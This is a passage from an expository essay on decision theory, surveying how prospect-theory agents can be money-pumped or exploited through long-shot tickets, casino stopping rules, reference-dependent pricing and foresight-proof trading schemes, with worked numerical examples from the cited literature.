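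For the firm's average profit to be unbounded, the agent's value function must also keep rising. If an extra dollar stopped mattering above some level, longer odds would eventually make the ticket worse for the agent, even with a larger prize. A limit on prizes also limits the profit. If the firm can't pay more than $1 million, its most profitable ticket for the 1992 agent offers about a 1.1% chance of winning that amount, at a price of about $16,600. The firm earns $5,600 on average, or about a third of the price.

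The firm can't earn more than the buyer has. If the buyer has $1,000, the firm can bring its average profit as close to $1,000 as it likes by lengthening the odds. Hinnosaar (2016), in *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers*, finds much the same for auctions, where finite budgets are the main limit on what a seller can extract.

Finally, the buyer must believe that the firm will pay. A firm that sells a million of the $1,000 tickets takes in $1 billion and expects to pay out about $36 million, so it can easily pay the prize. A firm that sells one ticket needs $36 million in reserve. Without the reserve, it can't pay the prize it is selling, and the buyer loses money because of a false belief about the seller, a mistake anyone could make.

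Very long odds aren't essential if the buyer is rich. *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, by Liu, Miller and Psomas, considers a buyer who values money linearly, has no loss aversion, and uses one weighting function for all outcomes. It shows that a single overweighted probability is enough to make this buyer lose on average. With γ = 0.61, for example, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.186, so the buyer will risk losing $22.90 for a 10% chance of gaining $100. The seller makes about $10.60 on average. Because the buyer values money linearly, they will accept the same bet at a thousand times the stakes, and the seller then makes about $10,600 on average.

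### A small gamble at every level of wealth

So far the agent has bought one ticket. In *Until the Bitter End*, Ebert and Strack (2015) study what happens when a naive agent can keep gambling for as long as it likes. Their argument has two steps.

The first step concerns a single gamble that gains ε(1 − p) with probability p and loses εp otherwise, which makes it exactly fair. If ε is small, the value function is almost a straight line over the range of outcomes, so the choice depends mainly on the decision weights. An agent well above or below its reference point will accept the gamble if it gives the better outcome more weight than that outcome's true probability. For an agent exactly at its reference point, this overweighting must also be strong enough to offset loss aversion, as it is under the usual estimates. An agent that strictly prefers the fair gamble to no gamble will also accept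 one that is slightly unfair. Ebert and Strack therefore find that at every level of wealth there is some small, skewed, unfair gamble that the agent wants.

The 1992 value function needs separate treatment because it is infinitely steep at the reference point, but the results are similar. With this function, the attractive gambles don't have to be small. The agent will pay $1.50 for a 1% chance of $100 and, by the same arithmetic, $150 for a 1% chance of $10,000.

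### A plan for every loss

The second step is that the agent can make a skewed gamble out of ordinary bets by deciding when to quit, so nobody needs to sell it one. Suppose it has $100 and plays a fair game for small stakes, planning to quit as soon as it has lost $1 or gained $99. Because the game is fair, the chance of gaining $99 before losing $1 is 1 in 100. The plan is therefore a skewed gamble, and the 1992 agent likes it.

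Ninety-nine times out of a hundred, the agent's wealth falls to $99, where the agent planned to quit. But it can now make a new plan, to quit at $98 or $198. The next table compares stopping with making a new plan at several levels of wealth. The reference point stays at $100, and each plan is to quit after losing another $1 or gaining $99.

| Current wealth | Value of stopping | Value of a new plan |
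|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | 1.03 |
| $99 | −2.25 | −0.79 |
| $98 | −4.14 | −2.50 |
| $199 | 57.04 | 59.21 |

The agent prefers the new plan every time, including at $199, where its original plan has succeeded. Ebert and Strack prove that this holds at any wealth, for any reference point and after any history. Their naive agent never stops gambling, even though it always plans to stop soon.

The proof covers processes that move continuously, like an idealised share price, even if they lose money on average. Over short distances, random movement matters much more than the average trend, so an agent that sets its limits close enough to its current wealth gets almost the odds of a fair game. The first step of the proof leaves room for slightly unfair odds. Each plan taken separately is therefore close to fair, but the average losses add up, and an agent that always plays on will reach zero with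 probability one. If it starts with $1,000 and loses $5 an hour on average, it will go broke after 200 hours on average.

The casino here only has to stay open, on the same terms for everyone, to bring this about. Green's outsider, by contrast, had to know the agent's preferences, time the draws and buy back what it had sold. Ebert and Strack find a similar result without a casino. An agent that holds an option to invest in an asset that tends to fall in value never uses the option, even if it could take a profit immediately. It always prefers to wait a little longer, and it ends up with nothing.

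By contrast, a risk-averse expected utility maximiser quits every fair or unfavourable game at once. Ebert and Strack also consider a risk-loving maximiser whose utility function curves upwards as fast as an exponential. Even this agent quits a process that loses money fast enough and fluctuates little enough.

Ebert and Strack think the prediction that people will gamble away everything they own is too extreme to be realistic, and they count it against the idea that probability weighting and naivety together describe people.

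### Gamblers who stop

In Barberis's model, naive gamblers do stop. The casino offers up to five even bets of a fixed size. The agent would turn down any one of these bets by itself because of loss aversion. But for a wide range of preferences, it will enter the casino planning to keep playing while it wins and leave if it starts losing. This plan turns the series of even bets into a skewed gamble.

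A naive gambler typically does the opposite, playing as long as it can while it is losing and quitting once it has won a significant amount. After some wins, the agent no longer overweights the big prize, and the value function makes it cautious about gains. After a loss, the value function makes it willing to take risks to break even, and the losses it wanted to avoid are now too likely to be overweighted.

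The gamblers in this model can stop because building a skewed gamble from even bets takes several rounds, and eventually too few are left. In the last round, the agent can only take or decline an even bet, and it declines if it is ahead. Ebert and Strack point this out and then change one number, the chance of winning each bet, from 1 in 2 to 1 in 37. This is the chance of hitting a single number in French roulette, and it makes every spin a skewed gamble. With the usual payout of 35 to 1, the 1992 agent gives the possible gain from a $1 bet a weighted value of 2.18 and the possible loss 2.02, so it will bet even if only one spin is left. They find that the agent then never stops, however many rounds the casino allows.

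They accept that Barberis's result is reasonable for someone playing blackjack at $10,000 a hand, where the bets are large and nearly even. They say it is an empirical question whether a real market or casino offers gambles that are small enough and skewed enough.

Later work suggests that stopping while ahead is much more robust than stopping while behind. Xue Dong He and colleagues keep the even bets, fix the stake at $1 and remove the deadline. Under most published estimates, an agent that can bind itself to its first plan leaves after a limited loss. But however much a naive agent has lost, there is some chance it will play on. *A Casino Gambling Model Under Cumulative Prospect Theory* restores a deadline but allows many more rounds. Barberis's main findings still hold, and it is common for a naive gambler never to stop at a loss.

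### Letting a coin decide

Ebert and Strack compare stopping for certain with playing on for certain. Henderson, Hobson and Tse (2017), in *Randomized strategies and prospect theory in a dynamic context*, let the agent choose at random between the two and find that this can restore voluntary stopping.

For example, the agent with $100 has a plan to quit at $99 or $199, which has a value of 1.03. Suppose it first tosses a weighted coin, leaving at once with a probability of 30% and otherwise following the plan. As in the long-shot pump, cutting the 1% chance of the prize by 30% lowers its weight by only 18%. The chance of losing $1 falls from 99% to 69.3%, and its weight falls by 38% because the weighting curve is steep near certainty. The randomised plan has a value of 1.26, so in this case the agent's taste for mixtures leads it to prefer a plan that gives it a chance of leaving without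 gambling.

Tse's (2016) doctoral thesis, which contains a version of this work, also finds the agent's best plan in two simplified examples. In both, the plan includes some chance of ending with exactly the starting wealth. An agent that gets this chance by tossing a coin whenever its wealth is at the starting level will almost certainly quit immediately, because a continuous process returns to its starting point infinitely often in any period, however short. The agent can get the same odds of each outcome without a coin by planning to play for a while and then quit the next time its wealth returns to the starting level. A naive agent that plans this way never quits. The plans with and without the coin are equally good, so prospect theory alone doesn't predict which one the agent will follow.

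Tse also applies the 1992 value and weighting functions to a fair or favourable process. In that setting, being able to randomise can help an agent stop once it is far enough ahead, but the agent carries on if it is at or below its reference point.

The agent must also be able to commit, at least for a moment, to follow the result of the coin toss. If the result is to leave and the agent can reconsider, it will prefer another toss to leaving. An agent that never keeps to a stop-loss plan might not keep to a coin toss either.

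### Exploitation or a taste for gambling

Like any lottery player, the buyer of the one-in-a-million ticket loses only on average, and if it paid a little less than the most it was willing to pay, it wouldn't want its money back. Azevedo and Gottlieb's article lists "Dutch books" among its keywords, but that term usually refers to sets of bets that guarantee a loss, and a single ticket doesn't guarantee one.

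An expected utility maximiser can have tastes as expensive as paying $1,000 for a ticket worth $36 on average. Hinnosaar describes an auction for expected utility maximisers in which the winner usually gets the object free but occasionally has to pay an enormous sum. If the buyers' utility has a floor, perhaps because they can declare bankruptcy, the seller can keep raising that sum almost without making it rarer, and the seller's average profit has no upper limit. Hinnosaar compares these buyers to people who go without health insurance, who save the premium in most years and risk ruin in a few. (The 1992 agent would be unlikely to take part in this auction, because it overweights the small chance of an enormous payment.) If coherent agents can also lose without limit on average, a large average loss is no evidence of incoherence. Buying the single ticket is better described as showing a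 very expensive taste for gambling.

Repeated purchases are harder to defend. Suppose the agent buys one $1,000 ticket every week for 1,000 weeks, treating each purchase as a new decision with its current wealth as the reference point. It spends $1 million for about a 0.1% chance of winning $36 million. Offered all 1,000 tickets together at the start, it would have paid at most about $118,000. Liu and colleagues use the same weakness in a scheme where the seller offers a small losing bet round after round. The buyer accepts each bet because it likes that bet by itself, though any buyer that considered the whole series would refuse.

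The casino example shows the difference more clearly. An agent that arrives with $100 can leave at once, follow its plan to stop after losing $1 or winning $99, or gamble until it is broke. On arrival, it ranks the plan first and going broke last. If the gambles lose money on average and there is no time limit, it goes broke with probability one, an outcome it ranked below going home. A taste for gambling doesn't explain this sure loss, because the agent never wanted to gamble until it had nothing left.

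As with the ticket swaps, the agent loses partly because its forecast is wrong. An agent with the same weights and an accurate forecast would usually stay out of the casino. The naive agent has plenty of evidence that its forecast is wrong. If its limits are always $1 below its current wealth, it has already broken fifty plans to quit by the time it is down to $50.

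## Whether loss aversion protects the agent

How much loss aversion protects an agent depends on its reference point. A loss-averse agent seems hard to exploit because every money pump and lottery ticket requires it to give something up. Ebert and Strack name current wealth and expected wealth as the common choices of reference point, but the simplest case is a fixed one.

### A fixed reference point

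Suppose that an agent is loss-averse but weights probabilities linearly, and always counts gains and losses from $1,000. If it ends up with wealth W, it values the outcome at

u(W) = W − 1,000 if W is at least 1,000, and u(W) = 2.25 × (W − 1,000) if W is lower

Here u(W) is an ordinary utility function of final wealth with a kink in it. The agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of u(W), so its preferences satisfy independence. By Green's Theorem 1, no outsider can lead the agent to a dominated result from any starting position.

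The kink still affects its choices. If the agent has exactly $1,000, it turns down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, because the loss counts as $225. If it has $5,000, it takes the same bet, since neither outcome brings it near the kink. But λ isn't what keeps it safe from pumps, because an agent with λ = 1 and linear weights is just as safe.

With uneven weights, a fixed reference point may give no protection. If it lies below every possible outcome, no outcome counts as a loss, so λ has no effect. The long-shot buyer who measured outcomes from zero was in this position, and an outsider could pump that buyer round after round.

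### Counting the price as a loss

If the reference point is current wealth, the price of a ticket is a loss whenever the ticket fails to win. Take a 1% ticket that leaves the winner $1,000 ahead after paying for it. An agent with the 1992 weights, λ = 2.25 and linear value will pay at most the c that solves

w⁺(0.01) × 1,000 = 2.25 × w⁻(0.99) × c

The left side is 55.27 and w⁻(0.99) is 0.945, so c is about $26. A buyer who didn't count the price as a loss would pay about $55. Loss aversion therefore cuts the price by more than half, but the agent still pays more than the fair price of about $10. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88 instead of linear value, the agent would still pay $15.80.

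The effect is very different at shorter odds. Each ticket in this table leaves the winner $1,000 ahead:

| Chance of winning | Highest price | Fair price | Seller's average profit at the highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $26 | $10 | $16 |
| 5% | $69 | $53 | $15 |
| 10% | $107 | $111 | −$4 |
| 50% | $412 | $1,000 | −$294 |

Loss aversion protects this agent from 10% tickets and even bets, but not from long shots. The agent would need a λ of about 5.8 to pay no more than the fair price for the 1% ticket, and about 36 for a ticket with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning.

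Ebert and Strack express this contest between weighting and loss aversion as a general condition. Their never-stopping theorem requires at least one winning chance p for which

w⁺(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp) and w⁻(1 − p) < (1 − p) / (1 − p + λp)

If λ is 1, the right-hand sides are p and 1 − p, so the agent only has to overweight the win and underweight the loss. A higher λ requires more distortion. With λ = 2.25, a 5% chance must get a weight above 10.6%, and the 1992 curve gives it 13.2%. A 10% chance must get a weight above 20%, but the curve gives it only 18.6%.

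The condition comes from the tiny fair bet in the first step of their proof, with a gain of ε(1 − p) and a loss of εp. An agent standing at its reference point accepts it when

w⁺(p) × (1 − p) > λ × w⁻(1 − p) × p

If we multiply the first inequality in the condition by 1 − p and the second by λp, we see that the left side of the acceptance rule is above λp(1 − p) / (1 − p + λp) and the right side is below it, so the agent takes the bet.

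Ebert and Strack report that winning chances of up to 7.2% satisfy the condition at the 1992 estimates with λ = 2.25. However, the estimated exponents of 0.61 and 0.69 give a limit of about 8.4%, while a single exponent of 0.65 gives 7.2%. Under either limit, the bets don't have to be extremely skewed.

They also show that the condition holds whenever w⁺ near 0% and w⁻ near 100% both have slopes greater than λ. The 1992 curves are infinitely steep at those ends, so no finite λ rules out every long shot. But the fitted curves are unreliable there, and someone with a large λ who ignores very small chances could be safe in practice.

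### Why the outsider can't buy the ticket back

Selling tickets to the agent makes it lose money on average, but the long-shot pump made the loss certain. The outsider sold the agent a mixture for $60.46 and then bought back the ticket inside it for $55.27. An agent that counts the price as a loss would pay only about $37 for that mixture. Since the mixture pays $55.27 in cash 30% of the time, the outsider could no longer be sure of a profit, even if the agent gave the ticket back for nothing.

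The agent also demands a high price to sell the ticket back. *Third-generation prospect theory* (Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden, 2008) extends the cumulative model to agents whose reference point is a gamble. An agent that owns a ticket compares selling it with keeping it for each possible outcome of the draw. If it sells at price z, it gains z when the ticket would have lost, and it loses the prize minus z when the ticket would have won. It overweights the chance of that loss and multiplies the loss by λ.

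The ticket that the agent bought for $26 pays $1,026 in total. With linear value and the 1992 weights, the agent won't sell it for less than about $91.50, so the outsider would have to pay three and a half times what it received to buy it back.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this gap is general. Suppose the agent swaps g for f, adopts f as its reference point, then considers swapping back. Every gain in the first swap is an equal loss in the second. If the agent uses the same weighting curve and the same exponent for gains and losses, the values of the two swaps add up to (1 − λ) times a positive number. When λ is above 1, this sum is negative, so an agent that accepted the first swap must refuse the second. The 1992 weighting curves for gains and losses differ, but by far too little to close a gap between $26 and $91.50.

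With the same reference point, the agent also refuses the ticket swap from the common ratio game. Compared with the agent's $3,000 ticket, the $4,000 one offers a 20% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 5% chance of losing $3,000. With the full 1992 estimates, the agent values the gain at 114 and the loss at −288, so it keeps its ticket. It would keep it even with λ = 1, because the loss would be valued at −128 and still outweigh the gain. Most of the protection here therefore comes from using the owned ticket as the reference point, and loss aversion strengthens it.

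People seem to hold on to tickets in this way. Schmidt and colleagues cite experiments by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter, whose subjects typically refused to exchange a lottery ticket for an equivalent one with a different number, even when offered a small payment to switch.

None of this bothers a seller who never needs the ticket back. The seller can take the $26 and let the draw go ahead.

### Regret and cycles when the reference point moves

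A reference point that follows the agent's holdings blocks one kind of pump, but it also changes the agent's ranking of prospects whenever the agent trades. Sagi (2006), in *Anchored preference relations*, studies a condition meant to rule out regret. An agent violates this condition if it chooses one of two prospects, takes that prospect as its new reference point, and then prefers the other. Sagi proves that cumulative prospect theory violates the condition.

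For example, suppose the agent fits the 1992 estimates and can choose between $78 in cash and a 95% chance of $100. Relative to its wealth before the choice, it values the gamble at $76.85, so it takes the cash. Once it regards the $78 as its own, swapping it for the gamble means a 95% chance of gaining $22 and a 5% chance of losing $78. It values the gain at 12.0 and the loss at −11.6, so it will pay a 50-cent fee to swap, although it could have chosen the gamble at first without a fee.

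This fits Gustafsson's description of a money pump, and the agent ends up with a result dominated by one it could have chosen. The pump is weak, though, because it works only for cash amounts between about $76.85 and $78.73. It also runs only once, since the agent won't sell the gamble for less than about $95. Stronger loss aversion would help here, because if λ were above about 2.5, no cash amount would produce the reversal with this gamble.

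To take money from the agent repeatedly, a trader has to bring it back to where it started. Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, show that this can happen in Tversky and Kahneman's 1991 extension of prospect theory to bundles of goods. Take three bundles of coffee and tea: one packet of coffee and three of tea, two of each, and three of coffee and one of tea. The agent always judges a trade from the bundle it currently holds, using these values:

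| Change | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 2 | 13 | 17 |
| Gain 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Lose 1 | −13 | −10 |
| Lose 2 | −14 | −18 |

The agent starts with one coffee and three teas. It trades a tea for a coffee, and values the trade at 12 − 10 = 2. It makes the same trade again and gains another 2. It then holds three coffees and one tea, and a trader offers it two teas for two coffees. The agent values this trade at 17 − 14 = 3, so it accepts and is back at its original bundle. The trader could charge a little for each exchange and repeat the cycle.

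The agent is loss-averse throughout, since every loss in the table is larger than the matching gain. The trader can still exploit the agent because of diminishing sensitivity. Losing two coffees at once hurts hardly more than losing one, so a single big exchange can undo two small ones. Munro and Sugden conclude that cycles are possible if diminishing sensitivity to losses outweighs loss aversion.

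If value is linear on each side of the reference point, the money pump fails. Over a complete cycle, the agent gains and loses the same amount of each good, and each loss counts λ times as much as the gain it cancels. The values of the trades therefore add up to less than zero, so the agent refuses at least one. Loss aversion can still protect the agent if there is some diminishing sensitivity. Suppose the agent values two goods with power functions that share the exponent 0.88, and λ is 2.25. It gives up tea only for at least K times as much coffee, and coffee only for at least K′ times as much tea, where K × K′ = λ^(2/0.88), or about 6.3. It would therefore swap coffee for tea and back only if it ended up with at least about 6.3 times the coffee it gave up.

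Munro and Sugden know of no evidence that people trade in such cycles, and they propose a theory that rules them out by assumption. They prove that if an agent of this kind faces a fixed set of possible exchanges and makes worthwhile progress each period, it approaches the set of bundles it wouldn't want to leave. Their example family of preferences has smooth indifference surfaces at every reference point. Sagi proves that reference-dependent preferences with such surfaces always allow regret if some small change can always make the agent better off. An agent can therefore avoid cycles and still sometimes pay for an option it has just turned down.

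*Reference-dependent subjective expected utility* (Sugden, 2003) reaches a similar position for gambles. A restricted form of its theory excludes cycles and still explains why people ask more to sell a lottery than they would pay to buy it. But the theory weights probabilities linearly, so it removes the feature that made the long shots attractive.

### Buyers who expect to buy

Loss aversion itself becomes a weakness when the reference point is what the agent expects. Köszegi and Rabin's *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2002) adds feelings of gain and loss to ordinary satisfaction from consumption. Later work on pricing uses a version in which the reference point is the buyer's recent expectations, which must be correct. Buyers in this version don't distort probabilities, and they choose the best plan that they predict they will carry out.

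A shopper in this model values a product at $100. The shopper counts the value of the product and the price, then adds the value of any unexpected gain (η = 1) and subtracts three times the value of any unexpected loss (λ = 3). An unexpected loss therefore has a total weight of four (1 + 3), twice that of an equal gain (1 + 1). The shopper counts gains and losses in products separately from those in money.

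If the price is fixed and known, the shopper pays at most $100. The shopper can easily keep a plan not to buy at a higher price, because an unplanned purchase would feel like a loss of money. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2011) show in *Regular Prices and Sales* that a monopolist can earn more by making the price random.

Suppose the shop announces a 10% chance of a sale at $50 and otherwise charges $116.67. A shopper who planned never to buy would give in at $50. The purchase brings $50 of ordinary surplus and a further $100 for the unexpected product, against 3 × $50 for the unexpected payment. These cancel exactly, and the model assumes that shoppers buy when they are indifferent. The shopper knows this, so "never buy" is not a plan they can believe in. The remaining plans compare as follows:

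| Plan | Surplus from consumption | Expected gains and losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy only in a sale | $5 | −$27 | −$22 |
| Buy at either price | −$10 | −$12 | −$22 |
| Never buy (not credible) | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Buying only in a sale leaves the shopper unsure whether they will get the product, and the disappointments outweigh the pleasant surprises. Buying at either price removes that uncertainty. The totals are equal, so the shopper again buys, and pays $110 on average for something worth $100 to them. When deciding whether to accept the sale price, the shopper takes their expectations as given and ignores that being ready to accept it has already made them worse off.

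Heidhues and Kőszegi find that the shop profits most by spreading its sale prices over a range and keeping one high regular price, which it charges about 62% of the time with these values of η and λ. They call the sales manipulative because the shopper would have been better off expecting never to buy and then not buying.

A shop can get a similar effect with a bargain that runs out. In *Selling Substitute Goods to Loss-Averse Consumers* (Rosato, 2013), the shop offers two products to a buyer who wants only one. In the paper's numerical example, scaled to dollars, the better product is worth $300 to the buyer and costs the shop $180, while the plainer one is worth $200 and costs $100. Without the bargain, the shop would sell everyone the better product for $300 and make $120 per sale.

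Instead, it sells the better product for $150, below cost, but stocks enough for only a quarter of its customers. It charges the rest $300 for the plainer one. The $150 bargain is just cheap enough that nobody can plan to refuse it. A customer who arrives expecting to take something home and finds the bargain gone must either overpay or leave with nothing, and overpaying hurts less. On average, customers pay $262.50 for products worth $225 to them, and the shop's profit rises to $142.50 per customer. As with the random sale, customers are exactly indifferent at these prices between buying either product and buying only the bargain, and Rosato assumes that they buy either one.

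Customers in both shops lose money on average, though some do well. But they would have preferred to stay out of the market altogether, which distinguishes them from people who enjoy lottery tickets. They also knew the odds and correctly predicted their own behaviour, unlike the naive agents in the casino.

The schemes depend on buyers feeling gains and losses in the product separately from gains and losses in money. If a shopper added the two together and felt only the net gain or loss, Heidhues and Kőszegi's monopolist could do no better than a fixed price of $100. The monopolist would also hold no sales if finding out the day's price took enough money or effort, because a sale can tempt only shoppers who see the price. And if two shops announce their prices before the shopper decides which to visit, they compete by offering a fixed price. In that case, the shopper's protection comes from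 being able to choose where to form expectations rather than from loss aversion.

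## What foresight blocks and what it costs

Green's outsider profits because the agent expects to keep things it later gives up. A sophisticated agent avoids this mistake by using backward induction. It predicts what it would choose at the last decision, uses that prediction to settle the decision before it, and continues back to the present.

### Working backwards through Green's pumps

In the ticket swap, the agent owns a 25% chance of $3,000. The outsider charges $40 to replace the $3,000 with an 80% chance of $4,000, and $700 to reverse the swap once the agent has passed the first stage. A sophisticated agent considers the second offer first. It knows that once it has passed, it will value the chance of $4,000 at only $2,270, so it will pay the $700 to get its $3,000 back. Accepting the first offer would therefore leave it with $2,260 if it passes and a $40 loss if it doesn't. It refuses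 the offer because it can keep its original chance of $3,000 without paying anything.

The long-shot pump fails in the same way. The outsider asks $60.46 for a mixture that yields either $55.27 in cash or a ticket with a 1% chance of $1,000, and offers to buy the ticket back for $55.27. The agent foresees that it would sell the ticket, so it expects to end up with $55.27 either way and won't pay more than that for the mixture.

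To avoid the loss, the agent needs to know both its own later preferences and which offers are coming. If the outsider sells the mixture without mentioning that it will buy the ticket back, even an agent with perfect self-knowledge pays $60.46, sells when the second offer arrives, and loses $5.19. Gustafsson wouldn't count this against the agent's preferences, since the outsider hid the second offer.

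Foresight doesn't protect an agent against someone selling a single long shot, because the buyer has no later choice to predict. When there are later choices, a sophisticated agent compares accepting an offer with what it predicts would happen if it refused, so a trader can make money by arranging for something worse to follow a refusal.

### Paying to remove an option

The game with prizes of $3,000 and $4,000 already has this structure. The agent would most like to gamble on the $4,000, but it knows that it will take the $3,000 if it gets the chance. It will therefore pay someone to remove the $3,000 option before the first stage. The highest fee f solves

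w⁺(0.2) × (4,000 − f)^0.88 − 2.25 × w⁻(0.8) × f^0.88 = w⁺(0.25) × 3,000^0.88

which gives about $50. The second term is there because the agent counts the fee as a loss whenever it doesn't win. If it had to pay the fee only out of a $4,000 prize, it would agree to as much as $605.

Gustafsson turns this kind of preference into a money pump. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket for the gamble, which gives it a 20% chance of $4,000 overall. The trader says it will offer $3,000 for the ticket if the agent passes the first stage, but will drop this plan for $45 now. The agent knows that it would sell, and it prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 with the fee to a 25% chance of $3,000 without it, so it pays the $45 and keeps its ticket. It could have kept the ticket for free by turning down both offers, so the $45 is a sure loss.

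The trader's threat is just an offer to buy the ticket at a price the agent will gladly accept. It is also credible, because an 80% chance of $4,000 is worth $3,200 on average and the trader would pay only $3,000.

This meets Gustafsson's definition of a money pump. One could object that the free plan was never available, because the agent couldn't make its later self refuse the $3,000. Gustafsson answers a similar objection to another pump by agreeing that the first choice is sensible. The criticism applies to the preferences, which put the free plan out of reach. A resolute agent with the same initial preferences would carry out the plan without paying.

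The sophisticated agent still loses much less than the naive one, which lost $215 on average. It never pays more than about $50 per ticket, because at a higher price it would rather let the trader make the offer. Even a $50 fee hardly lowers its expected winnings. A 20% chance of $4,000 is worth $800 on average, or $750 after the fee, the same as the 25% chance of $3,000 it would otherwise have had.

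### Pumps designed to survive foresight

Philosophers first looked for foresight-proof pumps against agents with cyclic preferences, such as the dean's job candidate, who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose the candidate holds A, and the dean offers to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A at a fee. A candidate who works backwards sees that they would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave them with A minus the fee. They prefer C to that, so they take the first offer, refuse the second, and pay nothing.

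Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, gets around this with a persistent trader. There are three rounds, and if the candidate refuses an offer, the trader repeats it in the next round. In the last round, the candidate accepts whatever is on offer, since it is always something they prefer to what they hold. The earlier rounds then go as follows:

- In round two, a candidate who holds C can accept B and go on to A minus the fee, or refuse and get B in the last round. They prefer A minus the fee, so they accept.
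- A candidate who refused in round one still holds A in round two. They can accept C and go on to B, or refuse and end with C. They prefer B, so they accept.
- In round one, accepting therefore leads to A minus the fee, and refusing leads to B. The candidate accepts, makes all three trades and pays to get back to A.

Rabinowicz doesn't think this vulnerability alone shows that cyclic preferences are irrational. The pump also relies on a questionable prediction. To decide in round one, the candidate must predict what they would do after refusing, although refusing would be a mistake. Someone who has just made one mistake might reasonably doubt that they will choose well next time.

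Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, remove this problem by asking for the money first. The candidate holds A and gets up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the sequence:

1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

At the third offer, the candidate would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus the fee, so they pay the fee. Because each recommended choice ends the sequence, the argument works even if the candidate wouldn't trust their own judgement after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also add more offers, each costing one cent more than the next, until the candidate pays about $1 million at the start. This requires that the candidate would always pay one more cent for the contract they prefer.

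A prospect-theory agent with a fixed reference point has no such cycle to exploit, but a trader can still get it to pay to be left alone. Gustafsson uses this method against the preferences in Allais's best-known example, where adding the same outcome to two gambles reverses the preference between them. An agent that follows the 1992 version of prospect theory has such preferences for some prizes.

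Suppose a fair coin decides which of two gambles the agent will hold. After the toss, the trader will offer to exchange that gamble for another one, for a fee of $5:

| Coin | Agent holds | Certainty equivalent | Trader offers | Certainty equivalent before fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 34% chance of $2,400 | $703 | 33% chance of $2,500 | $720 |
| Tails | 33% chance of $2,500, 66% chance of $2,400 | $2,193 | $2,400 for sure | $2,400 |

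The agent would accept either exchange. But before the toss, it can see that the two together would leave it with the same prospects, a 50% chance of $2,400 and a 16.5% chance of $2,500, minus a $5 fee. So if the trader offers to go away for $4, the agent pays.

In the $3,000 game, the fee at least bought the agent a gamble it preferred to what it would otherwise have got. Here the agent pays $4 only to stop itself from wasting $5. The trader can't raise the price very far, because the agent won't pay more than about $5.80 for the exchange on heads. This pump therefore has no equivalent of the million-dollar version for cyclic preferences.

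An agent that uses its own ticket as its reference point would pay neither fee. It wouldn't sell an 80% chance of $4,000 for $3,000, and it wouldn't make the exchange on heads, so it would have no later trade to guard against.

### Refusing free information

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that anyone who violates independence will sometimes turn down free information. In the $3,000 game, for example, suppose the result of the first stage is already in a sealed envelope, and the agent may open it before choosing between the $3,000 and the gamble.

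If the agent opens the envelope and finds that it has passed, it will take the $3,000, so opening the envelope gives it a 25% chance of $3,000. If it leaves the envelope closed, it will choose the gamble and have a 20% chance of $4,000, which it prefers. A sophisticated agent therefore refuses to look, and would pay up to $50 to have the envelope destroyed. A naive agent sees no reason to refuse, because it expects to choose the gamble anyway.

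An expected utility maximiser is never worse off for getting information, since it can ignore what it learns. Wakker presents this as an argument for independence. The argument assumes only that the agent can predict its later choices, not that it ought to approve of them. Wakker admits that people can have other reasons for not wanting information, such as fear or the effort of dealing with it, and sets these aside by assuming that the information changes only the agent's probabilities. Wakker also accepts that some readers may find this circular, because one could then explain any violation of independence by saying that the information must have changed something else.

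Not all information is unwelcome to this agent. Schlee (1990), in *The Value of Information in Anticipated Utility Theory*, shows that under rank-dependent weighting, perfect information never has negative value, although imperfect information can. The envelope is imperfect because it doesn't reveal whether the gamble would win:

| What the agent learns before choosing | Resulting prospect | Certainty equivalent |
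|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% chance of $4,000 | $868 |
| Whether it passed the first stage | 25% chance of $3,000 | $737 |
| Everything | 20% chance of $4,000, 5% chance of $3,000 | $957 |

An agent with perfect information can pick the better option in every case, so it does at least as well as it would have done by choosing without that information. In a later note, Schlee extends this to a much wider class of theories and shows that a weak dominance axiom is exactly what an agent needs to welcome perfect information. Wakker's argument therefore works only with partial information, which is the kind people usually get.

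Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from Wakker's. Lara Buchak defends a theory in which rational agents can give extra weight to bad outcomes. In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if this is rational, avoiding evidence can sometimes be commendable. The problem extends beyond agents that distort known probabilities. In *Value of Partial Information*, Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) find that information can have negative value for agents who don't know the probabilities precisely, depending on their attitude to this ambiguity.

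### Never starting to gamble

Foresight has its largest effect in the casino, where Ebert and Strack's naive agent plays until it is broke. In *Never, Ever Getting Started*, Strack and Ebert study an agent that knows it will change its mind but can't commit to a plan. They find that under most versions of prospect theory, this agent never gambles or invests in the stock market, however high the expected gains.

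Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019), in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*, explain why a plan to stop after a small loss or a large gain is attractive at the start but not when the agent has almost reached the gain. By then the plan offers a very likely small gain and an unlikely large loss, and the agent overweights the loss.

For example, the agent with $100 would like to play a fair game for $1 a round until it has $99 or $199. If it gets to $198, continuing gives it a 99% chance of one more dollar and a 1% chance of falling back to $99. With the 1992 estimates, it values continuing at 51.9 and stopping at 56.5, so it would stop. The agent knows this from the start, so the most it can plan to reach is $198. But then it would stop at $197 for the same reason, and so on down to $101. The only plan left is to stop at $99 or $101, which is an even bet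 of $1, and the agent refuses it because of loss aversion.

The agent avoids losing everything it has to a casino, but it also gives up potentially large gains, because it turns down every investment, however profitable. According to Strack and Ebert, it takes fewer risks than an expected utility maximiser with the same utility function and no probability weighting.

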